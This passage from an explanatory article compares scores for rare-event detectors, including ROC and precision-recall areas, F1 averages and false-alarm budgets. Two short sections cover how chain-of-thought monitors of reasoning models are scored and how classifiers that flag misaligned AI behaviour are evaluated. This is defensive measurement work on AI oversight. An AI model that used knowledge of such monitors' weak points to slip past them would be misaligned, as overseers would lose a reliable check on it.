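| 1% | 0.925 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.925 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.8% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, balanced accuracy is still 0.925, but there are about 55 false alarms for every correct one. Balanced accuracy at this prevalence gives one miss the same weight as 999 false alarms. The detector is good if that weighting matches the real harm, but it probably isn't if someone has to spend an hour on every alarm.

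Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) argue in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* that people should choose a score to fit the purpose, and complain that researchers often choose one because others in their field use it.

Balanced accuracy can also reward crude rules. Suppose half the windows in the running example come from a busy site where all 200 events happen, and the other half from a site where nothing ever does. A rule that flags every window from the busy site has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.51. Its balanced accuracy is 0.755, not far below the real detector's 0.791, but its Matthews correlation is only 0.14, compared with the detector's 0.48. A constant baseline protects against predictors that ignore the input, but this rule uses part of the input, the site.

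Collot and colleagues want to know how often something happens, so a judge that makes many individual mistakes can still be useful to them if its error rates are stable. But a person answering alarms needs most, or at least enough, of those alarms to be real. Precision at the prevalence expected in use directly measures the fraction that are.

### Recall times specificity

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Guan and colleagues introduced another combined score to measure how well this monitoring works. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes its simple form as recall multiplied by specificity. This is called *g-mean²* because it is the square of their geometric mean.

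Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a version of this score in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* to test whether models become harder to monitor when they learn to reason more briefly. In one experiment, they added a sentence to medical questions, such as one saying that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. The monitor read only the chain of thought and had to tell whether the added sentence had changed the model's answer.

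The product of recall and specificity is zero for a monitor that always raises an alarm, because its specificity is zero, and for one that never does, because its recall is zero. But a monitor that flags a share θ of cases at random has an expected score of θ(1 − θ), which reaches 0.25 out of a maximum of 1 for a coin flip. The score therefore lacks a constant baseline for trivial predictors.

Multiplying recall by specificity can rank an informative monitor below a coin flip. A cautious monitor with a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99 scores 0.198, while a coin flip scores 0.25, even though the monitor's J (recall plus specificity minus 1) is 0.19 and the coin flip's is 0. A score above 0.25 does mean that the monitor did better than chance on that test, because recall and specificity must then add up to more than 1, which makes J positive.

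In experiments like the medical one, some models would have chosen the wrong answer even without the added sentence. The monitor shouldn't have to flag those cases, so the score adjusts recall to allow for them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the adjusted figure is only an upper limit on the true recall, and that more data may not eliminate the difference. It therefore also calculates the score with a lower limit, to check whether an improvement after training appears under both.

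### Matching the score to the purpose

| Purpose | Score | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize errors that all do equal harm | Accuracy, next to that of silence | Prevalence must match real use |
| Minimize harm when a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm | k × misses + false alarms | k may differ between users |
| Send alarms to people who must check each one | Precision at a required recall | Calculate it at the prevalence in use |
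| Rank detectors on one test set, with random alarms at zero | Matthews correlation or kappa | Values from tests with different prevalence are not comparable |
| Compare detection across places with different prevalence | J or balanced accuracy | Can look excellent when most alarms are false |
| Predict how much of a difference between models a judge will show | J | The judge's error rates must be the same for every model |
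| Choose a judge when there are few responses per model | Matthews correlation at the models' prevalence | Needs an estimate of that prevalence |
| Allow for mistakes in the reference labels | Error rate, or the angle from the Matthews correlation | Silence has a low error rate when events are rare |
| Follow a forecast from common to extreme events | Extremal dependence index | Unreliable with few alarms |
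| Compare reasoning monitors with published results | Recall × specificity | A coin flip gets 0.25, so report J as well |

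## Scores over all thresholds and their random floors

The scores so far measure a detector's performance at one threshold. Before anyone has chosen a threshold, people usually compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve or by average precision. Both depend only on how a detector ranks the examples, but they behave very differently when events are rare.

### Two curves from one ranked list

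Suppose a detector scores ten windows, three of which contain events. To draw the curves, sort the windows from the highest score to the lowest and lower the threshold past one window at a time:

| Rank | Window | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Event | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Null | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Event | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Null | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
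| 5 | Null | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Event | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Null | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | Null | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 9 | Null | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | Null | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate. It starts in the lower left corner, then moves up 1/3 at each event and right 1/7 at each null window. The area under it equals the share of event-null pairs in which the event has the higher score. Here the top event outranks all seven null windows, the next outranks six and the last outranks four, so the area is 17/21 = 0.81.

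The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall for the same ten rows. It zigzags because a false alarm lowers precision but leaves recall unchanged. *Average precision*, the usual summary of the area under the curve, is the mean of the precisions at the events, here (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72.

### What a random ranking scores

A random ranking is as likely to place an event above a null example as below it, so its ROC area averages 0.5 at any prevalence π, though the best of many random rankings will score higher. Its precision stays near π at every threshold, so its average precision is about π, as *EventGPT* (2026), a paper on modelling bank customers' histories, also notes. The always-null predictor gives every window the same score, so its ROC area is 0.5 and its average precision is π.

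The floor for average precision is further above the prevalence in short lists. With three events in ten windows, the prevalence is 0.3 but random rankings average 0.45, because a single event ranked near the top by chance raises the score considerably. In the running example, random rankings average 0.021, barely above the prevalence of 0.02.

An average precision of 0.30 is therefore poor if 25% of examples contain events, since random ranking would score about 0.25. If only 0.5% of examples contain events, the same score is sixty times the random floor. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports this ratio of average precision to prevalence (π) as an "enrichment ratio". Like the gain in precision over chance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/π, so a perfect detector would score 4 at 25% prevalence and 200 at 0.5%.

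*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a heart condition, points out that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1.0 at any prevalence. But small flaws in a ranking reduce precision much more when null examples are so numerous. Suppose a detector in the running example ranks 490 null windows first, then all 200 events, then everything else. Its ROC area is 0.95 because each event outranks 95% of the null windows. Its average precision is only about 0.16, and no more than 29% of its alarms are correct at any threshold.

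### The case for precision-recall curves

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) simulated detectors at five levels of skill. It tested them on balanced data, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, and on unbalanced data with 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves were the same on both, but the precision-recall curves of the imperfect detectors were lower on the unbalanced data.

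Two of the simulated detectors have the same ROC area, 0.80, but make their mistakes in different places. The one with "good early retrieval" fills the top of its list with events and leaves others far down. The one with "poor early retrieval" ranks few events very low but lets many null examples near the top. Their score distributions imply these results on the unbalanced data:

| Recall | Good early retrieval: false alarms | Precision | Poor early retrieval: false alarms | Precision |
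|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 93% | 543 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 625 | 44% | 1,591 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 4,096 | 16% | 3,313 | 19% |

Someone who can follow up only a few hundred alarms should choose the detector with good early retrieval, but the ROC area doesn't show this. On the balanced data, the other detector would have a precision of about 75% at a recall of 0.5, yet its point on the ROC curve is the same as on the imbalanced data.

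Saito and Rehmsmeier then re-examined a published comparison of software that finds genes for microRNAs, short molecules that help to regulate other genes. They ran five tools on the test set from the original study, where 6.9% of the examples were positive, and on a new set from a worm's genome, where 0.8% were:

| Tool | ROC area, original test | ROC area, worm test | Precision-recall area, original test | Precision-recall area, worm test |
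|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| Random ranking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.008 |

On the worm test, RNAmicro has the largest ROC area, but MiRFinder has twice its precision-recall area because it does better among the top-ranked candidates. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every tool except MiRFinder as close to random on precision. That slightly understates RNAmicro's performance, since its precision-recall area is more than six times the random floor, although most of its candidates would still be false.

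Prevalence accounts for only part of the drop between the two tests. Four of the tools also lost ROC area, so they ranked the worm examples less well. The negatives in the original test were shuffled gene sequences, which were probably easier to reject than the real candidates in the worm test. RNAmicro was the exception, because its ROC area rose slightly while its precision-recall area fell to a tenth, roughly in line with the floor. A reader who saw only the precision-recall areas would wrongly conclude that it ranked the worm examples much worse.

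### When the two areas disagree

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that one detector's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere in the ROC plot if and only if the same is true in the precision-recall plot. The proof compares the detectors at equal recall, where they have the same number of true positives. The one with fewer false positives therefore has both the lower false positive rate and the higher precision.

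The two areas can therefore rank a pair of detectors differently only if their curves cross, but the disagreement can then be extreme. In an example from Davis and Goadrich with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one detector ranks over half of the positives near the top and has an ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The other has a larger ROC area, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038.

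### Why straight lines inflate the area

A detector with few distinct scores gives only a few points on each curve, so software has to fill the gaps. In the ROC plot, a straight line between two points is correct, because an operator could reach any point on it by flipping a weighted coin to decide which of the two thresholds to use for each example.

The same coin produces a curve that sags below the straight line in the precision-recall plot. In another of Davis and Goadrich's examples, one threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives, and a lower one gives 10 and 30. Between the two thresholds, each extra true positive comes with five extra false positives. At 7 true positives there are 15 false ones, so precision is 0.32, not the 0.40 given by a straight line. The error can be much larger when the points are far apart. For a curve built from a single point with a recall of 0.02 and perfect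 precision, the correct area was 0.031, but straight lines gave 0.50.

Detectors that output only hard labels suffer most, because they have a single point. The running detector's point is at a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.40. Average precision fills the gaps with steps and gives 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.25. Straight lines from a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, through that point, to the always-event predictor give 0.50, twice as much for the same 300 alarms. (The ROC area from a single point is simply the balanced accuracy, 0.79.)

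Published results contain errors of this kind. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, gave ten popular tools the same predictions of which blood cells belonged to a certain immune type. The tools returned six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. The choice of tool also changed rankings in a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, where one of the 13 teams came first by three of the calculations and last by seven. Chen and colleagues advise against straight-line interpolation and ask researchers to name the software, its version and the method. Naming the library alone isn't enough because scikit-learn, for example, offers both straight-line interpolation and average precision.

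### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, propose rescaling both axes so that the floor no longer depends on prevalence. Their reference is the always-event predictor, which has a precision of π and a recall of 1. A detector whose precision or recall is below π has a lower F1 than this predictor, so they rescale the range from π to 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

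recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

For the detector in the running example, precision gain is 0.38 / (0.98 × 0.40) = 0.969 and recall gain is 0.58 / (0.98 × 0.60) = 0.986. Applying the same formula to F1 gives the average of the two, 0.978. The always-event predictor has a precision gain of 0, a recall gain of 1 and an F1 gain of 0.5 at any prevalence. A random ranking has a precision of about π at every threshold, so the area under its gain curve is about zero.

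The new axes also make straight-line interpolation correct. Flach and Kull object that the area under the ordinary precision-recall curve is an arithmetic mean of precisions, whereas F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. That area can therefore favour a detector with a lower expected F1. The area under the gain curve, however, is directly related to the expected F1 gain.

But gains are hard to read when events are rare, because even low precision gives a high gain. At a prevalence of 2%, a precision of 0.10 gives a gain of 0.82, and the running detector's gain is 0.969 even though three in five of its alarms are false. The area also has no lower limit, so a few very low values can dominate an average. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, one model's median area was 0.87 but its worst was −71.6, so the benchmark reports medians. *meval* (2025), a toolbox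 for analysing model performance, adds that the area is often ill-defined in small, very unbalanced samples. The curve should start where recall equals π, but if a test has only ten events, the first correct alarm already takes recall to 0.10.

### The dispute over precision-recall area

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that precision-recall area isn't always a better score than ROC area when events are rare, because the two scores differ in which mistakes they count most, and rarity alone doesn't determine which mistakes matter. Many researchers believe that precision-recall area is always better for rare events, a claim that McDermott, Zhang and colleagues found in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing for it.

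Their argument starts by writing the two areas in the same form. Set the threshold at each event's score in turn, and let F be the false positive rate there and A the share of all examples flagged. Then

ROC area = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (F / A)

Dividing by A makes false positives count more at high thresholds, where there are few alarms. In the list of ten windows, swapping ranks 2 and 3 puts an event above a null window and raises average precision by 0.11. Swapping ranks 5 and 6 also corrects one pair but adds only 0.03. Either swap raises the ROC area by 1/21, or about 0.05.

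Correcting a misordered pair higher in a ranking tends to improve precision-recall area more than correcting one lower down, which matters when a dataset mixes groups with different prevalence. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that this always holds, which is slightly too strong. In a list of ten null windows, then ten events, one null window and a last event, moving the last event up one place raises the precision at its rank by 0.024, while moving the top event up one place raises the precision at its rank by only 0.009.

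In such a dataset, most high scores belong to the group with more events, so improving the ranking within that group raises precision-recall area most. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking most increased one of the two areas. Choosing changes by ROC area improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing them by precision-recall area favoured the group with more events and, in the more realistic version, made the ranking within the other group worse. That version had 100 examples per group, so the group with 1% prevalence had about one event in each simulated dataset.

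The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained models on four datasets, including court and hospital records, and compared groups by sex and by race. Where the groups had similar prevalence, the results were mixed. The bias towards the group with more events grew with the difference in prevalence, but it was mild. In event detection, the groups might be a site with many events and one with few. A developer who selects models by average precision over both sites could choose one that has barely improved at the site with few events, so it is safer to calculate the score for each site as well.

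Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three detectors at prevalences of 1%, 10% and 50%. The ROC areas and their order stayed the same, so rare events do not inflate the ROC area. Precision-recall areas changed drastically, and neither subtracting the floor nor dividing by it removed the effect, because the size of the change depends on the detector. They recommend using the ROC area up to a false positive rate of 0.1 to tell good early retrieval from poor. This works in their simulations, but the limit is loose for rare events, since it allows 980 false alarms for 200 events in the running example.

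Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) write in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading". On their view, ROC area (AUROC) measures how well a model separates people with and without a disease, but no value of it can show that the model is useful. They object that precision-recall area combines this separation with an unstated judgement about how harmful errors are. They recommend reporting ROC area together with a check of the predicted probabilities and a measure that weighs the harms explicitly.

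The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that ROC area can be high even when the list of flagged examples is full of false alarms. Their critics correctly reply that this is not caused by a flaw in how ROC area measures ranking. If people will act only on the highest scores and false alarms are expensive, average precision is the better guide. McDermott and colleagues agree for cases such as choosing molecules for expensive drug tests. They prefer ROC area when misses have serious consequences or when nobody knows how people will use the detector. Even then, ROC area gives no extra weight to events with low scores, which the detector is likely to miss.

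Recent papers still differ in the scores they use. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier's warning that ROC area can mislead when events are rare. The Wolff-Parkinson-White study selects models by average precision, because a screening tool starts with the highest-ranked cases, and also reports ROC area. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) tries to maximize recall while limiting the share of alarms that are false, and uses neither average precision nor ROC area.

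### Recall at a false alarm budget

Both areas include thresholds that nobody would use. An alternative is to set the threshold to give a chosen low false positive rate and report the recall there. Random alarms flag the same share of events as of null examples, so the floor for recall equals the chosen rate at any prevalence. At the running detector's false positive rate of 1.8%, random alarms would have a recall of 0.018, compared with the detector's 0.60.

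*PSA*, a forum post addressed to AI safety researchers, recommends that evaluations of classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour report recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It also recommends plotting ROC curves with logarithmic axes, which spread out the low rates. The post responds to a comparison in which every classifier had an ROC area of about 97% to 99%, so the scores were too close to show which would work best with few false alarms. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand with certainty is serious, but its ROC area may be no larger than that of an attack that does slightly better than guessing on everyone. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), which tests small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, also reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%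 alongside ROC area.

The right rate depends on how many examples the detector sees and how many alarms people can check. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day and 0.1% means about 3. In general,

false positive rate = (alarms people can check − expected correct alarms) / null examples

If the 10,000 windows in the running example arrive in one day and the staff can check only 50 alarms, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.5%. An evaluator can skip the formula and lower the threshold until the detector raises 50 alarms a day on realistic data. Measuring very low rates takes many null examples, since at 0.1% only about ten of the 9,800 null windows would set off alarms.

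Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing a minimum specificity or recall because the minimum isn't based on how much harm each error does. If the harms are known, the threshold should be based on them. For instance, doctors who consider a missed ovarian cancer nine times as bad as unnecessary major surgery should operate when the probability of cancer is at least 10%. A budget makes more sense when staff time is the limit.

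A threshold that meets the budget in testing may not meet it later. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) tests a model that warns of rare episodes in financial securities. Its threshold came from one set of data and stayed fixed on another:

| Target false alerts per security per year | Actual false alerts | Episodes caught |
|---|---|---|
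| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% |

The gap can be larger when a detector moves to a new site. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared how well 11 detectors caught simulated cyberattacks, using a simulated chemical plant and data from a real liquid-sodium cooling test facility. With a false positive budget of 0.1%, the classical statistical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven attack types on the simulator at one of the milder severity levels. Detection rates fell on the real facility's data, by amounts that varied with the detector and the attack. Detectors that ranked well on one process tended to rank well on the other, but their alarm rates did not carry over. An operator can therefore use results from elsewhere to shortlist detectors, but has to set the threshold on local data.

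## Several event types and one null class

Many detectors must classify events as well as find them. A model that processes a screen recording might label each window "click", "scroll" or "nothing". Each class then has its own precision, recall and F1, and getting a single score means averaging across classes. Depending on the average used, a model that always predicts "nothing" can score anywhere from 0 to 0.98 on the same data.

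### Micro, macro and weighted averages

*Micro-averaging* adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all the classes and calculates one F1 from the totals. *Macro-averaging* calculates F1 for each class and averages the scores equally, so a class with 50 examples counts as much as one with 9,800. A *weighted average* weights each class's F1 by the number of examples in that class.

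Some researchers compute macro-F1 differently, by averaging precision and recall over the classes and then taking the harmonic mean of those averages. Suppose one class has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.18, so the mean F1 is 0.18, but averaging precision and recall first gives 0.55. Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why only Micro-F1?*, average the F1 scores, citing earlier work that found this method less favourable to biased classifiers.

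Micro-F1 is often just accuracy under another name. Suppose each of N windows has exactly one true label and gets exactly one predicted label, and the null class counts like any other. A correct prediction is a true positive for its class. A wrong prediction counts twice: if the detector calls a click a scroll, that is a false negative for "click" and a false positive for "scroll". With E wrong predictions, the totals are N − E true positives, E false positives and E false negatives, so

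micro-F1 = 2(N − E) / (2(N − E) + E + E) = (N − E) / N = accuracy

Micro-averaged precision and recall are also (N − E) / N. This equality no longer holds if the average leaves out a class or if an example can have several labels. So if a paper on a single-label task reports different values for micro precision and micro recall, its average must have left something out.

### A worked example

Suppose the 200 events in the running example are 150 clicks and 50 scrolls. The detector still raises 300 alarms, and 120 of them fall on windows with an event, but 10 of those name the wrong type:

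| True label | Called click | Called scroll | Called null | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 100 | 5 | 45 | 150 |
| Scroll | 5 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Null | 130 | 50 | 9,620 | 9,800 |

The detector's F1 is 0.52 for clicks, 0.17 for scrolls and 0.987 for the null class. The always-null predictor's F1 is 0 for clicks and scrolls. For the null class, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.98, so its F1 is 0.990.

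| Average | Always-null | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1, all three classes | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| Weighted F1, all three classes | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Macro-F1, all three classes | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Micro-F1, clicks and scrolls only | 0 | 0.440 |
| Macro-F1, clicks and scrolls only | 0 | 0.347 |

Micro-F1 over all three classes ranks silence above the detector, as accuracy does. Weighted F1 puts the detector ahead, but by so little that a reader could take the two for equals. Macro-F1 separates them clearly, yet still gives silence 0.33, which might pass for modest skill. That score is a third of the null class's 0.990. With K classes, silence gets nearly 1/K, so the floor is close to 0.5 with one event type and 0.05 with nineteen classes. (Balanced accuracy, extended to several classes as the mean of their recalls, gives silence exactly 1/K.)

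Only the averages over clicks and scrolls give a score of zero to a model that never predicts an event. Other trivial rules also score very low on these averages, such as labeling every window a click, which gets a micro-F1 of 0.029.

### Out of the average but still in the test

The null class should therefore stay out of the average, but the null windows have to stay in the test. A null window that the detector calls a click still counts as a false positive for "click", and a click that it calls null still counts as a miss. Only the correct rejections drop out. For the two event types together,

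micro-F1 = 2 × correctly named events / (alarms + events)

which is 220 / 500 = 0.44 for the detector.

Deleting the null windows from the test is a different procedure that raises scores much more. It would erase 180 of the detector's 190 wrong alarms, raising its precision from 0.37 to 0.92 and its F1 from 0.44 to 0.69. *TRACE-TS* (2026), which trains language models to explain what a person is doing from sensor data, removes null windows from two datasets before both training and testing. This is understandable, since a model can hardly explain why no activity took place. But scores computed without null windows do not measure how often the model would report an activity when there was none.

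Researchers who extract information from text have long included null examples in their tests but left the null class out of the average score. In named-entity recognition, a program marks the names of people, places and organisations, and tags every other word "O", for "outside". O tags make up over 90% of all tags in the datasets of *From BERT to T5* (2026), so a program that tagged everything O would be more than 90% accurate. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder) sets out the scoring rule for a well-known contest in this field. Precision and recall apply to whole names, not single words, and a name counts as correct only if its type and boundaries both match exactly. The English test has 5,648 names among 46,435 words and punctuation marks, and a program that finds none of the names gets no credit for correctly tagging everything else O.

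The contest also had a more demanding baseline than marking nothing. This baseline marked only the names that had appeared in the training data with a single type, and all sixteen competing systems beat it.

Relation extraction asks how two names or terms in a sentence are connected, for example whether one person is the other's spouse. In *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built TACRED, a standard dataset for this task. Of its 106,264 examples, 79.5% have the label "no relation". They kept these examples so that models trained on the data would not predict relations where there are none in real text. In one of them, the sentence mentions a person called Baldwin and the title "chief executive", but the title belongs to somebody else.

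Their main model has a micro precision of 65.7% and a micro recall of 64.5%. These would be equal if the average included "no relation", so that class must have been left out, which Harbecke and colleagues describe as the usual practice. In the test set, 12,184 of 15,509 examples have no relation, so a model that always gave that answer would be 78.6% accurate but have an F1 of zero.

Including "no relation" in the score can also hide differences between real systems. A set of hand-written patterns found only 23.2% of the relations and got an F1 of 36.6%, while the main model found nearly three times as many and got an F1 of 65.1%. The published figures imply that, with "no relation" included, the patterns were about 83% accurate and the main model at least 85% accurate, so the gap in accuracy could be as small as two points.

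### Key presses in game video

Players often hold several keys at once, so a model that infers key presses from video makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each key. Accuracy then counts every key in every frame, and micro-F1 no longer equals it, because a key wrongly marked as pressed adds a false positive without a matching false negative.

Earlier work typically reported a single accuracy figure. In 2022, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reported 90.6% for a model trained on 1,962 hours of labelled Minecraft play. Pillai and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that such a figure can hide failures on rare keys, so they score each key separately.

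The main test uses Trackmania, a racing game. The W key accelerates, A and D steer, S brakes, and the space bar returns the car to the start. From five frames (a quarter of a second of video), the model estimates the probability that each key is down. It was trained on about 25 minutes of play and tested on about 23 minutes from other recordings. Drivers press W about four times as often as either steering key and use the space bar only once per episode. The exact frequencies appear only in a chart with a logarithmic scale.

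The team compared a small convolutional network, a video transformer and a hybrid of the two. One version of the hybrid received *optical flow*, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moved between frames. Another was first trained (pre-trained) to group clips in which the player pressed the same keys.

| Model | Accuracy | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | W | A | S | D | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
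| Convolutional | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.902 | 0.434 | 0.075 | 0.415 | 0.008 |
| Transformer | 0.887 | 0.817 | 0.637 | 0.907 | 0.698 | 0.567 | 0.755 | 0.256 |
| Hybrid | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.746 | 0.921 | 0.837 | 0.648 | 0.823 | 0.502 |
| Hybrid with flow | 0.929 | 0.878 | 0.791 | 0.920 | 0.829 | 0.655 | 0.822 | 0.728 |
| Hybrid with flow and pre-training | 0.938 | 0.895 | 0.793 | 0.920 | 0.869 | 0.688 | 0.870 | 0.618 |

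The hybrids with and without flow both have an accuracy of 0.929, but their macro-F1 scores are 0.791 and 0.746. Almost all of the difference comes from the space bar, where adding flow raises F1 from 0.502 to 0.728. F1 for the other four keys changes little, and those changes nearly cancel out. Accuracy therefore hid an improvement, but the improvement rests on the rarest key, which drivers may have pressed only a few times in 23 minutes. Pillai and colleagues trained each model once and say that more runs may be needed to measure the benefit of flow.

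The last row has the opposite problem. Pre-training raises the scores for steering and braking by three to five points but lowers the score for the space bar by eleven, so macro-F1 hardly changes. Someone who looked only at macro-F1 would conclude that pre-training did almost nothing.

Pillai and colleagues mention that a predictor that always presses W would do well on an aggregate score, but they don't score that predictor or any other trivial one. The accuracy and micro-F1 in the table's last row give a rough estimate that drivers held between 1.3 and 1.6 of the five keys at a time, so a predictor that never pressed a key would be 67% to 74% accurate. The convolutional network's accuracy is well below that, at 48.9%.

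Its F1 for W is much higher, at 0.902. But if drivers held W in 82% of frames, which is plausible in a racing game, always pressing W and no other key would also get an F1 of 0.90 on W. That strategy would have an accuracy of 80% to 86% over all five keys, but a macro-F1 of only 0.18. None of the models scores above 0.921 on W, so the W scores may be very little evidence of skill.

A stronger baseline is a model trained to play the game, which has to choose the next keys without seeing what happens afterwards. According to Pillai and colleagues, such a model typically gets an F1 of about 0.9 on W and 0.8 on the steering keys. Their best model gets 0.87 on steering, and they suspect that it has partly learned what drivers usually do instead of reading the keys from the picture.

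They also trained the last version on Cyberpunk 2077, a first-person action game. Accuracy was 0.911, less than three points lower than on Trackmania, while macro-F1 fell from 0.793 to 0.617.

### When a common event hides a rare one

Leaving out the null class doesn't help if one event type dominates the rest. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that finds mouse and keyboard actions in screen recordings, to turn online tutorials into training data for AI agents that use computers. They tested it on 23 hours of video with 20,282 actions, 70% of which were clicks. They counted a detection as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the true action in time.

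| Action | True events | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 14,247 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Type text | 2,040 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Scroll | 1,691 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Drag | 1,462 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Press a key | 842 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| All, pooled | 20,282 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The detector found only about 70 of the 842 key presses. If it had never reported a key press, its pooled F1 would still be 0.78. From the macro-F1 of 0.64, a reader could suspect that the detector does badly on some type of action, but would need the separate rows to see which one. An agent that learns from these recordings will see far fewer key presses than people make. Lu and colleagues attribute the misses to how little a key press changes on the screen.

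### Wearable sensors

A weighted average can make a failed model look respectable. *Beyond Confusion* reports weighted F1 to account for the large null class in activity data. In one of its tasks, recognising gestures such as opening a drawer, 72.7% of the data is null. A model that always answered "null" would therefore score 72.7% on accuracy and 61.2% on weighted F1. One of the six methods, which combines convolutional layers with a recurrent network, averaged 72.9% on accuracy and 61.2% on weighted F1, so it had probably learned to call nearly everything null. Such a model's macro-F1 over the task's 18 classes would have been about 5%, which would have made the failure obvious.

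The null class is even larger in everyday life. For *Exploring the Impact of the NULL Class on In-the-Wild Human Activity Recognition* (2024), nine people wore smartwatches on both wrists at home and at work and labelled their activities with a phone app. Only 5.47% of the 106.68 hours of data showed any of the seven target activities, such as eating or washing hands. The team reported macro averages because, they note, class imbalance inflates weighted averages.

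They also tried to fix the imbalance by repeating the rare activities in the training data, which mostly increased both the events found and the false alarms. Correcting each prediction using its neighbours in time then removed many of the false alarms. Together, the two steps raised the best F1 for whole events from 0.52 to 0.64 on the data used for choosing methods. On the final test, F1 was at least 0.97 for brushing teeth, combing hair and washing hands, but the model never detected drinking or taking medication. The final test was only about a tenth of the data, so even the high scores are based on few events.

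Macro-F1 is still a common choice. *HeteroWear* (2026) uses it as its main score because accuracy can obscure failures on less common activities. In a 2026 contest to recognise 18 workout exercises, the organisers averaged F1 over those exercises and the null class. With 19 classes, including the null class does little harm, since a system that always predicts it scores at most 0.053. Kooklan's system, described in *An Error Budget for Shuffled Multimodal Windows in the 3rd WEAR Challenge* (2026), reached 0.92 on the contest's hidden test data. In his own simulation of the test, 79% of the remaining errors involved the null class. That class supplies only one of the 19 scores, but these errors also lower the exercise scores, because each is either a missed exercise or a false alarm.

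Some apparent false alarms on null windows are labelling mistakes. In the contest's training data, one participant's entire last session of nearly 24 minutes was labelled null, although the person was exercising. Kooklan's system recognised exercises in much of it, and he left the session out of his scores. This mistake is easy to make because null is often the default label. The smartwatch app, for example, recorded "Nothing" until the wearer chose an activity.

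### The cost of macro averages

Macro averages give a class with a handful of examples the same weight as a class with thousands, so a few predictions can change the result. Harbecke and colleagues give an extreme case from SemEval, a dataset of relations between nouns, such as cause and effect. Of the two language models they compared, BERT-EM had the higher micro-F1 (89.1% against 88.4% for PTR), but PTR had the higher macro-F1 (87.8% against 82.7%).

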